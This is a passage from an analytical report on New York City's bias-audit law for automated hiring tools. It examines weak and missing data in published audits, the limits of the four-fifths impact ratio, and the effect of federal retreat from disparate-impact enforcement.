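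A ratio above 0.8 makes publishing less risky, but a plaintiff can still use the figures. An employer may therefore prefer not to have an audit done at all. Wright and colleagues compare this to other fields in which organisations avoid research that could expose them to legal claims. An employer that has an audit done but doesn't post it may have to hand it over in a lawsuit, whereas one that never calculates its ratio has no audit to hand over. Both are breaking the law if their tools are covered.

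There is little direct evidence that lawyers told clients to break the law. Fisher Phillips warned in July 2023 that audit results could expose employers to liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, but advised them to review their tools, find an auditor and prepare to publish. Wright and colleagues only suggest that lawyers "may advise" clients that non-compliance is less risky. Blair came closer to such advice when she told Maurer that disclosure invites scrutiny, and contrasted it with "more of a wait-and-see approach" until the city enforced the law in earnest. She was describing the choice employers faced, and lawyers may tell their clients something different in private.

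The published figures are consistent with some employers and vendors withholding poor results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools, possibly most, would fall below that figure. But employers and vendors do publish some poor results. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

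### The federal retreat since April 2025

When New York began enforcing its law, employers had good reason to fear federal action, because the EEOC had announced in May 2023 that it would apply the four-fifths rule to automated hiring tools. But on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the order makes it difficult for the EEOC to pursue cases over hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. The agency then decided to close all pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025).

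The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, went further in a memorandum to the EEOC's chair on 9 June 2026. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. It argues that they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. The Justice Department said in its announcement that the opinion helps implement the 2025 order.

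The opinion would make a low impact ratio much less useful to a plaintiff. A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The Office of Legal Counsel would require strong proof that the practice itself caused the disparity. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related, so an employer would need only a rational business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that any alternative was just as effective and caused less disparity.

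New York's audits could still help with the first of these steps, because each examines one tool rather than the employer's whole workforce. An audit based on pooled data would help less, since the disparity might come from other employers' applicants.

Disparate impact remains in Title VII, where Congress wrote it in 1991, and Burrows points out that the provisions still protect workers from unfair screening by AI. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes that the June opinion is not binding. Private plaintiffs and many state agencies can still bring these claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer with a low ratio therefore has less to fear from the EEOC, but a rejected applicant could still sue.

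If employers had withheld audits mainly because they feared the EEOC, more audits should have appeared after April 2025. The most complete count stops in November 2024, so nobody can yet say whether that happened.

The retreat may also give employers less reason to act on a poor audit result. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change to hiring is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that replaced its software because the audit showed a low ratio for Black applicants could be accused of discrimination. New York's law relies on employers responding to their published figures in this way.

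Further federal changes could affect the audits' method. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed abolishing the workforce reports from which New York takes its categories of sex, race and ethnicity. It also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and has sent that proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree cautions that the agency's regulatory agenda is a statement of intent and does not change existing law. Auditors could still calculate the impact ratio the same way after either change, but the city might have to define the groups itself.

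Meanwhile, the risk of a city fine appears to be rising. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells employers to expect more aggressive enforcement from the Department under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff. A higher chance of a fine and a lower chance of federal action both make publishing an audit more attractive to an employer that accepts the law covers its tool. They matter much less to an employer that says its software counts for no more than an interview. That employer still has no duty to publish if its claim is true, and the Department would have to examine its hiring process to show that the claim is false.

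## What the published audits measured and reported

Employers that published an audit differed widely in the data they used and how much they disclosed. Gerchick and colleagues give the fullest account of these audits, based on the 116 they collected. They entered every result in a common table, in which each row gave the size, rate and impact ratio for one group of applicants, along with details such as the auditor, the year and the type of data. Team members each read some of the audits closely and discussed what they noticed, and the team checked every row against the original document.

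The researchers corrected only minor slips. Some audits gave a selection rate that did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number of applicants in the same table. The researchers recorded these figures as published, because correcting them would have raised more questions than it answered. Their statistics therefore describe what auditors reported, including any mistakes.

The three busiest auditors were Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, which each produced 20% of the audit reports, and BABL AI, which produced 16%. So one auditor's habits can noticeably change the totals, as they did for the ratios above 1 discussed below.

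### Real applicants and invented ones

Three-quarters of the audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the auditor had used, although the rules require the summary to state the source of the data.

LANDED, whose software helps employers screen applicants and schedule interviews, does not record applicants' sex or race. Its auditor, Conductor AI, therefore invented 35,000 applicants, 5,000 for each of seven racial and ethnic groups, half of them male and half female. It then gave each one a random score between 0 and 100. LANDED (2024) reported a lowest impact ratio of 0.95, as did LANDED (2025), for which Conductor AI used the same method.

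A random function, not LANDED's software, produced these scores. Random scores don't depend on group, so about half of each group will score above the median. The smallest groups had 2,500 members, enough that chance would usually move their scoring rates by only a percentage point or two. A ratio below 0.8 was therefore practically impossible, regardless of how the software treats real people.

The Department set no requirements for what test data must contain, but the law requires a bias audit to "assess the tool's disparate impact", and an audit can't do that with random numbers. LANDED's *AI Disclosures* still lists annual audits by a "qualified, independent third party" among the company's safeguards against algorithmic discrimination.

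Other auditors used test data differently. BABL AI's 2024 audit of an image analysis system from HackerRank, which makes software for testing programmers, relied on test data that produced equal selection rates for every group. The auditing company FairNow creates synthetic résumés, according to the OECD's online entry on the method, *FairNow*. If the tool then scores the résumés, the results at least depend on the tool. But they may not match the results for real applicants, whose résumés differ in ways the auditor may not have thought of.

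### Pooled data and duplicate results

Historical data come from real applicants, but often not from applicants to the employer that posted the audit. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer posted, covers assessments of interns and new graduates. For "adaptability", it gives selection rates of 68% for 7,161 men and 65% for 3,884 women, and an impact ratio of 0.95 for women. DCI had pooled applicants from several employers across the country. Gerchick and colleagues found the same results in an audit posted by Burlington.

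Gerchick and colleagues found "silent duplicates" only in DCI's audits, and all but one of the affected reports covered HireVue's tools. The exception was posted by the bank Wells Fargo, and the researchers could not identify the vendor. Some duplicates appeared within a single report, because DCI had calculated results at two cut-offs and a group's figures were sometimes identical at both. Pooling probably explains many of the duplicates across employers, but the researchers could not find the cause of every one.

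Some employers post the vendor's audit. Jump Trading, for example, posted BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), an audit of the matching model that the vendor Eightfold sells to many employers.

Auditors also combine data across jobs and employers in different ways. DCI analyses each employer's use of a tool separately and averages the results. In its *AEDT Bias Audit* of the tool Fit Score, Conductor AI first rescaled the scores from different types of job to make them comparable. An audit posted by the insurer Swiss Re compares each applicant with the median for the job they applied for, although the Department's formula uses the median of the whole sample. There may be good reasons for each choice, but they produce different quantities under the same name, so an applicant who sees 0.90 in one audit and 0.95 in another can't tell which tool treats their group better.

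### How many ratios fell below 0.8

Two research teams reached very different figures for how often the published results fell below the four-fifths threshold:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gerchick and colleagues | Audits with at least one ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Gerchick and colleagues | Sets of results with at least one ratio below 0.8 | 23% |
| *Null Compliance* | Individual ratios below 0.8 | 9 of 386 (2%) |

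The differences come largely from whether the figure is a share of groups or a share of audits. A complete audit compares two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and 14 combinations of the two, for a total of 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 2% to 3% chance of falling below 0.8, as in the sample of Wright and colleagues, and the ratios varied independently, about 42% of complete audits would contain at least one ratio below that level. Real ratios are not independent, because the combined groups contain the same people as the larger ones, but the example shows how low ratios can be rare among individual groups and still appear in many audits.

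The 23% is between the other two figures because Gerchick and colleagues counted each way of grouping applicants separately, so a tool's results by sex are one set and its results by race are another.

The samples also differ. Wright and colleagues counted each distinct report from 2023 once. Gerchick and colleagues collected reports for another year and kept duplicates, so a low ratio in a pooled HireVue audit could count several times. They left HackerRank's image analysis and plagiarism detection tools out of this part of the analysis because being "selected" by those tools is bad for the applicant. A high selection rate there means the opposite of what it means elsewhere.

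All of the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing them by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of White applicants' rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

Some of the low ratios may be due to chance. In Pfizer's audit, women of two or more races had an impact ratio of 0.79 for adaptability, but there were only 63 of them, and one more selection would probably have raised the ratio above 0.8. Auditors are allowed to omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removes many results of this kind but also removes information about small groups. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of impact ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. One audit, by Holistic AI for the property company Lendlease, gave no impact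 ratios by race or ethnicity.

The 53% figure is the most useful for deciding which tools need a closer look. But it overstates how often an applicant belongs to a group with a low ratio, because an audit counts toward the 53% even if only one small group has a low ratio.

### Why some ratios were above 1

By definition, an impact ratio should never be above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that was. Most of those audits were DCI's audits of HireVue tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington.

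DCI calculates the rates and ratios separately for each employer's use of the tool, because it considers the jobs and applicants too different to merge. It uses the same comparator group for all of them, the group with the highest selection rate among those with enough applicants across the different uses. The published selection rate is the ordinary average of the separate rates. For the published impact ratio, DCI averages the logarithms of the separate ratios and converts the result back into a ratio. Another group's average ratio can exceed 1 if the comparator group doesn't have the highest rate at every employer, or if a group with too few applicants to be the comparator has a higher rate overall.

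The published impact ratios can be hard to reconcile with the published selection rates. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2024), another audit based on data from several employers, reports a selection rate of 50% and an impact ratio of 1.67 for men of two or more races. The comparator group, White women, has a selection rate of 79%. Dividing 50% by 79% gives 0.63, which would suggest a serious disadvantage for men of two or more races, but the published ratio suggests a large advantage.

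Both figures can be correct under DCI's method. There were only 16 of these men. DCI includes a group only where at least three members scored above the cut-off and at least three below, so all 16 must have come from one or two uses of the tool. If White women had a selection rate of 30% there, the men's ratio would be 0.50 ÷ 0.30 = 1.67. White women's average of 79% includes other employers where they did much better. DCI warns that readers can't calculate its combined ratios from its combined rates, but an applicant who skips the methodology couldn't make sense of the table.

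Choosing a comparator group that doesn't have the highest rate also raises the other groups' ratios. In Pfizer's audit of an "agreeableness" assessment, the comparator is Black women, with a rate of 62%. Asian women have a rate of 76% and a ratio of 1.22. Black men have a rate of 59% and a ratio of 0.94, but dividing their rate by that of Asian women gives about 0.78. That figure is approximate because the published rates are averages. Gerchick and colleagues used the ratios as auditors reported them, so they may have missed some disparities that the Department's formula would have revealed.

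DCI has a reasonable case for keeping employers separate, and it notes in a footnote that some of the city's requirements do not match current professional practice. The only other audit with ratios above 1 came from the business data company ZoomInfo. That audit seems to have used a comparator from the groups that made up more than 2% of the data, then included a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate.

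### Missing information

In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish that date. Some employers may have posted it elsewhere. Eightfold (2025), for example, states on a web page separate from the audit that it began using its own matching model in April 2018. The researchers also could not identify the type of job in 62% of the audits or the auditor in 3.4%. Audits often lacked a version number, so few readers could tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next.

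Missing demographic data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. In several audits, the excluded applicants far outnumbered those with known demographics. Applicants don't have to disclose this information, and the Department does not let auditors infer it.

To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratios consistent with the published figures. Take one group and assume that every applicant with unknown demographics belongs to it. Its selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of these applicants and highest if it selected them all:

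lowest rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

The bounds on the impact ratio are the group's lowest and highest possible selection rates, each divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known members and the top group's rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.90. If there are also 50 applicants of unknown demographics, the group's lowest possible rate is 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30, and the highest is 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63. Dividing these by 0.5 gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. A ratio above 1 means this group would itself have the highest rate, but the researchers kept the other groups' rates fixed to simplify the calculation.

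On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, the ratio could be almost anything if even a few applicants' demographics were unknown.

The 70% comes from assuming, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belong to it. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that this is unlikely to be true of any one group. It also cannot be true of several groups at once. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that unknown applicants belong to the various groups in the same proportions as known applicants. If the group in the example makes up 40% of known applicants, it would gain 20 of the 50 unknown ones, and its ratio would be between 0.75 and 1.08. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 drops to 28%.

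The proportional assumption is the more plausible of the two, but it is probably inaccurate. After reviewing research on how employers collect demographic data, Gerchick and colleagues concluded that applicants with missing data are unlikely to have the same demographic mix as the rest. The 28% is also still a worst case, not the share of ratios that were actually below 0.8, because the lower bound assumes that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group.

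Auditors could narrow the range without knowing anyone's race, because the tool also gave results for the applicants whose race was unknown. If the audit in the example had reported that the tool selected 25 of these 50 applicants, the group could have gained at most 25 rejected or 25 selected applicants, and the range would have shrunk to between 0.72 and 1.12. For applicants whose race is unknown, the law requires audits to report only their number, although Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing their results as well.

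### Two audits from 2026

The audit posted by the accounting firm PwC (2026) consists of only a few paragraphs and one table, and names neither the tool nor the auditor. PwC reserves the right to argue that the law does not cover its use of the tool.

PwC had data on 95,715 applications, and most applicants with known demographics passed. The lowest impact ratio by sex is 0.97. By race, 86% of White applicants passed, compared with 70% of Asian applicants. That gives Asian applicants a ratio of 0.81, so an applicant who looked only for ratios below 0.8 would miss the gap. Asian applicants are the largest racial group in the table, with 41,715 applications, so a small sample can't explain the gap.

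PwC says it used historical application data because it had not yet deployed the tool, so it is less clear what the figures measure. PwC may have run the new tool on old applications, or the table may show how an earlier process treated those applicants. In the second case, the audit provides little information about the tool.

PwC also mentions that some applicants' sex or race was unknown, but doesn't give the number, which the rules require. The table includes 3,668 more people in the comparison by sex than in the one by race, so at least that many had no recorded race. If the process had rejected about 780 Asian applicants among them and selected no others, the Asian ratio would fall below 0.8. That would be unusual, but a reader can't rule it out.

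BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) is far more detailed. The 21-page report covers Eightfold's AI Interviewer, which uses a large language model to question candidates aloud. Software transcribes the answers, another language model scores the transcript, and the hiring manager sees only the overall score. The comparison by sex uses real interviews with 1,250 men and 395 women, and gives women a ratio of 0.99. It leaves out another 1,235 people, 43% of the total, whose sex was unknown.

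Eightfold had too little data on race, so it used a language model to simulate candidates in interviews for its most common roles. The simulated candidates had 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive". A separate step generated names for each racial and ethnic group, and a candidate's name was the only indication of their race. The lowest ratio in the racial comparison was 0.96.

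This test is better than using random scores because the tool assessed the interviews. It can show whether the tool responds to a name, but not how it treats real applicants whose accents, ways of speaking or careers differ. The report describes no separate test of the speech transcription. At the start of the report, BABL AI draws "special attention" to the use of synthetic data and warns that real interviews may differ, but it still passed the tool.

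The calculation also differs slightly from the Department's. The Department defines the scoring rate as the share of candidates who score above the median, but Eightfold counted those who scored at or above it. This is why every racial group has a scoring rate of at least 65%, when no more than half of a sample can score above its own median. Including candidates who score exactly at the median can hide a disparity. If 40% of men and 30% of women score above the median, and another 25% of each group score exactly at it, the women's impact ratio is 0.75 under the Department's definition and 0.85 under Eightfold's.

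### What it means to pass

The law sets no pass mark, but vendors and auditors often announce that a tool has passed. Gerchick and colleagues give several examples. The vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard for the vendor Beamery marked every result green, meaning "clear", although the audit used only test data. BABL AI issues formal pass opinions, and the researchers found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool on any point.

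In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Lange and colleagues set out BABL AI's criteria. A company must describe its tool and data, calculate the required ratios, name someone responsible for the risk of bias, and carry out a risk assessment. The company does its own testing. BABL AI interviews staff, inspects samples of the data, observes some procedures, then decides whether the company's evidence meets the criteria.

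A tool can therefore pass with a ratio below 0.8. For lower ratios, the criteria in the 2026 report call for a justification from the company based on the possible causes. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 could pass if the company had measured the ratio properly and explained it well enough. There may be no published failures because companies that fall short never have a report to publish. BABL AI says that it drafts the report and certifies the tool once the company has met the criteria.

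Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) puts "We passed" above the results for the company's matching model, where the lowest ratio is 0.88. Most readers will understand "passed" differently from Eightfold, which acknowledges that no audit can certify a tool as free of bias. Eightfold also reports that the comparison by sex covers 23.8 million records and leaves out 75.0 million, while the comparison by race covers 15.4 million and leaves out 85.6 million.

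So much data is missing that the extreme bounds are almost useless. Men's reported ratio is 0.96, but it could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.50. A more realistic calculation assumes that the unknown records contain men and women in the same proportions as the known ones, and that the unknown women scored as well as the known women. Men's overall ratio would still drop to a worrying 0.8 if 47% of the unknown men reached the median score, compared with 60.5% of the known men. There is no evidence that the unknown men did so much worse, but the audit's data don't rule it out.

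Vendors sometimes claim more than their auditors do. The bank Standard Chartered posted pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, which summarises a 2025 audit of a game-based assessment. In the summary, pymetrics says the results show that its tools are "fair and unbiased". In the attached report, BABL AI states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free". The summary's comparison by race also covers about 126,000 fewer applicants than its comparison by sex, and pymetrics doesn't explain why in the summary.

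Even complete data and equal selection rates would not justify the vendor's claim. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that equal impact ratios do not show that a model treats individuals without bias or assesses their qualifications accurately. In an extreme case, LANDED's random scores gave every group nearly the same chance but had nothing to do with anyone's ability to do the job.

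## Mathematical tests of the required metrics

An auditor can have complete records, follow the Department's formulas exactly and still publish a ratio of 1.0 for a tool that gives one group far fewer interviews. The risk is greatest for tools that score candidates, because the scoring rate depends only on whether each person scores above the median.

Suppose a tool scores 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer then interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 15 from the first group and five from the second. The selection rates for interviews are 15% and 5%, a ratio of 0.33, even though the auditor calculated the impact ratio correctly.

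### Differences that the median misses

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Local Law 144* before the rules were final. They worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the busiest auditors under the law and may gain from more elaborate requirements. But anyone can check the examples they constructed.

The tests start from statistical parity, a common definition of fairness for scores, which requires the same share of every group to reach any given score. The Department's metrics cover much less. Its first draft of the rules compared the groups' mean scores, and the final rules compare the shares above the median, a single point in the distribution.

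The mean was a worse choice than the median because a vendor could raise the ratio of two groups' means without changing anyone's place in the ranking. If the groups average 60 and 50 points, the ratio is 0.83. Adding 100 points to every score raises it to 0.94. The median doesn't have this flaw, and Filippi and colleagues accept that it was an improvement.

Both metrics fail in the first constructed case. Two groups have scores that follow bell curves centred on 50, but one group's scores are bunched together and the other's are spread out. The means and medians are identical, so both metrics give 1.0. With standard deviations of 5 and 15, which are within the range tested, a cut-off of 60 advances 2% of the bunched group and 25% of the spread-out group, a ratio of 0.09. A cut-off of 40 advances 98% and 75%, a ratio of 0.76, and the spread-out group is now worse off.

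The median can mislead even when the two groups' score curves have the same shape. Suppose two equally large groups have scores with standard deviations of 10 and means of 50 and 47.5. The ratio at the median is 0.82. If the employer advances only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio is 0.60, so the published 0.82 would understate the disparity. If it rejects only the bottom 10%, the ratio is 0.95, and the published figure would overstate the disparity.

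Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements, both of which use the impact ratio at every possible cut-off:

average ratio = the mean of the impact ratios across all cut-offs

pass share = the share of cut-offs at which the impact ratio is at least 0.8

An auditor who knows roughly how many applicants the employer rejects can give more weight to the likely cut-offs. Without that knowledge, the auditor gives every possible rejection rate equal weight.

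They tried the metrics on scores for 77,460 real candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. Checking each model by sex and by ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In four of them, the median and the company's own cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for some group:

| Model and group | Ratio of means | Ratio at median | Ratio at actual cut-off | Average ratio | Pass share |
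|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 50% |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 50% |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 65% |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 66% |

The median-based metric failed to detect a low ratio in three of these cases, although the difference in model 1 was trivial. In model 2, it indicated a problem that did not exist at the company's cut-off. The ratio of means was never close to 0.8.

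The proposed replacements did not do clearly better. The average ratio stayed above 0.8 in models 3 and 5, where the median was most misleading. The pass share was low in all four models, including model 2, where the actual ratio was 0.912, well above 0.8. The simplest option, calculating the ratio at the cut-off the company used, did work. Filippi and colleagues recommend this when the cut-off is known and offer their replacement metrics for when it isn't. Gerchick and colleagues also call the median unrealistic and want auditors to report disparities throughout the distribution, along with the cut-offs that employers set.

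### Small samples and statistical significance

The law requires auditors to publish ratios, but not any measure of how much chance might have affected them. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) illustrates the problem with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. Both have an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.67 for men instead.

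Fisher's exact test, one of the tests that courts use, makes the difference clearer. It gives the probability of a gap at least this large if sex made no difference to who was hired. The last row adds a third, larger firm:

| Applicants of each sex | Men and women hired | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 100 | 30 and 20 | 0.67 | about 14% |
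| 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 0.67 | less than one in a million |

The smallest firm hired five people, so a three-to-two split was the most even one possible, and it still fails the four-fifths rule. Even at the firm with 100 applicants of each sex, the difference in selection rates would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A confidence interval would show readers how uncertain that firm's ratio is. The 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.09, so the data are consistent with severe disadvantage for women or with none.

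In the largest audits, a significance test alone would cause the opposite problem. If a tool selected 50.0% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women, the gap would be statistically significant even though the ratio is 0.996. The law review article *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* argues that such tests have little practical value for very large datasets and proposes replacing them with a flexible standard of reasonableness. Some courts already consider both whether a gap is likely due to chance and whether it is large enough to matter. An auditor could address both questions by publishing the ratio with its confidence interval.

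### Choosing the comparison group from the results

New York's formula compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, and nobody knows which group that will be until the results are in. The top group often has the highest rate partly by luck, especially if it is small, so the comparison tends to make the other groups look worse.

Suppose a tool selects people at random, with a 50% chance for everyone, and an audit covers 30 people in each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. On average, luck alone would give the top group a selection rate of about 65% and the bottom group about 35%. The ratio between them would be just over 0.5, compared with about 0.9 if each group had 1,000 people. A low ratio among the combined groups may therefore be due to chance unless the groups are large.

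A tiny group can also change every other group's ratio. If a tool selects five of the six members of one group and half of every other group, the other groups all have a ratio of 0.60. If the auditor leaves the tiny group out under the 2% rule and stops using it as the comparison group, the other ratios rise to 1.0. The auditor's discretionary decision about six people would determine whether the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule.

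Fixing the comparison group in advance would remove some of this luck, but someone would have to decide whom to compare with whom. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whom a court might compare with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

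New York avoids that dispute by counting only applicants. This is practical, but it means that an employer's recruitment affects its ratio. Suppose an employer advances half of its male applicants and 20 of 50 women, a ratio of 0.8. If it then advertises more widely to women and advances 30 of 100, the ratio falls to 0.6 even though more women advance. Discouraging women from applying could raise the ratio. The 1978 federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule warn about both effects, but New York's formula doesn't account for either.

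The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or rejections. If a tool advances 98% of men and 96% of women, the impact ratio is 0.98, which is close to parity, but women are twice as likely to be rejected. This matters most for tools that screen out few people.

### Job performance, age and disability

Equal selection rates can also hide a difference in how well a tool assesses each group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants, 50 of whom could do the job well. The tool selects 50 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. In the first group it selects 45 of the 50 good candidates, but in the second it selects only 25, no better than chance. A good candidate therefore has a 90% chance of being selected in the first group and a 50% chance in the second, and the audit can't reveal this difference.

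To detect this, an auditor would need to know how well people perform in the job, and employers rarely have that information about applicants they rejected. Raghavan and Kim explain that under the 1978 guidelines, if a test's selection rates showed an adverse impact, the agencies considered it discriminatory unless the employer could justify it, for example with a study showing that the test was valid for the job. New York adopted the comparison of rates but not the requirement to justify a poor result.

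A group ratio also can't identify which applicants a tool treated unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes changing the details in an application that reveal a protected characteristic, scoring it again and checking whether the decision changes. In a test on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people whose outcome the substitution would have changed, against 6% for a review based on group membership. The test favored the method, because Barach defined a biased decision as one that the same substitution would reverse. The data also concerned income rather than hiring, and the method can detect only the influence of details that the auditor changes.

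The required audits also omit age and disability, so they could not have detected the age limits in iTutorGroup's software. The omission of age also matters in a larger, nationwide age discrimination case over screening software from Workday, a vendor of human resources systems. Barach notes that a court has preliminarily certified the case. Gerchick and colleagues recommend adding age, disability and pregnancy to future audits.

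Age would be fairly easy to add if employers collected it, because an auditor could compare applicants under 40 with those 40 and older, whom federal law protects from age discrimination. Disability fits the formula less well. A timed test may disadvantage people with one condition but not another, and many applicants prefer not to disclose a disability. A single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide serious problems, while separate ratios for each condition would often be based on only a handful of people.

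### Choosing the data or the model

A company can improve its published ratio without making its tool fairer. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, a company tries many models or samples and reports the one with the best fairness result. The company may not realise that the result was largely luck.

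In one experiment, they trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software designed to reduce the gap between the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. For each type, they divided the data at random into a training set and a test set, measured the gap on the test set, and repeated this ten times with different divisions:

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division that most favoured logistic regression |
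|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair of the four on average, but a company could present it as the fairest by reporting only the most favourable division. Moving a model to a new population also changed its measured fairness. A logistic regression model trained and tested on one Boston county had a gap of 8.7 points, which grew to 30.6 points in a more rural part of the region. A New York employer that relies on an audit of applicants from elsewhere likewise can't be sure that the results apply to its own applicants.

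New York's rules make this possible because they don't fix the period that an audit must cover. Suppose a tool's true ratio is a little below 0.8, and the data from any one quarter has a 20% chance of putting it above 0.8 by luck. A company that can choose among five quarters has a 67% chance of finding at least one above 0.8. The experiments by Black and colleagues used lending and credit data, so they show that the opportunity exists but not that any New York employer or auditor exploited it.

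They suggest that companies could commit to a method before they see the results, keep a record of every analysis and report confidence intervals. A regulator could also test models on data that the companies have never seen, and change the data regularly so that nobody can tailor a model to it.

A company that searches among models for a less discriminatory one is doing what the law's supporters hope for. Equally accurate models can have very different effects on each group, and *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a less discriminatory model with the same performance almost always exists. To tell a real improvement from a lucky one, the company has to measure the chosen model again on fresh data, which New York does not require.

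### What Eticas found when it automated the audits

The auditing company Eticas ran into several of these problems when it built software to carry out the required audits. Its founder and its lead data scientist describe them in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Eticas has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells the software as a "lite" version of a fuller product that offers some of the extra analysis it recommends. The report also doesn't give the number of audits the company examined.

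Eticas found that the law sets too few requirements for the data. The mix of applicants in some published audits led the company to suspect that the records came from outside New York. The rules allow historical records from any place or period, but they restrict test data, so Eticas goes too far in saying that companies could use any dataset. Eticas would limit audits to data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. This would make results easier to compare and make it harder for companies to choose a period with favorable results, but smaller employers would have fewer records, which would make their ratios less certain.

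Its proposal to abolish the 2% rule involves the same trade-off. Eticas uses census figures to show that Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial New Yorkers each make up less than 2% of the city's population when counted separately by sex. Together they number about 250,000. The threshold applies to the applicants in an audit, not to the city's population, but small groups are the most likely to be left out of the results. Publishing their ratios without confidence intervals would fill that gap with unreliable figures.

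The company also points out that an audit covers only one step in hiring. A ratio for a ranking tool can't show whom managers interviewed, who received an offer or who accepted it. Auditors depend on the data their clients provide, so Eticas wants regulators to re-examine a small random sample of audited systems in full. This would address dishonest reporting, which a better formula could not fix.

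### The case for a simple ratio

The impact ratio is easy to calculate. An auditor needs only the tool's results and the applicants' sex and race, and does not have to inspect the software or wait to see who does well in the job. Eticas criticises the metric but concedes this advantage. Readers can also check the division themselves.

Comparable measurement is valuable because human decisions are hard to measure. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, observe that it is nearly impossible to isolate the source of a disparity in a human gatekeeper's overall judgement, whereas an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and can be measured under controlled conditions. A uniform formula also prevents auditors from choosing whichever fairness metric makes the client look best. More sophisticated measures can reintroduce that freedom. For example, the average ratio proposed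 by Filippi and colleagues depends on how much weight the auditor gives each cut-off.

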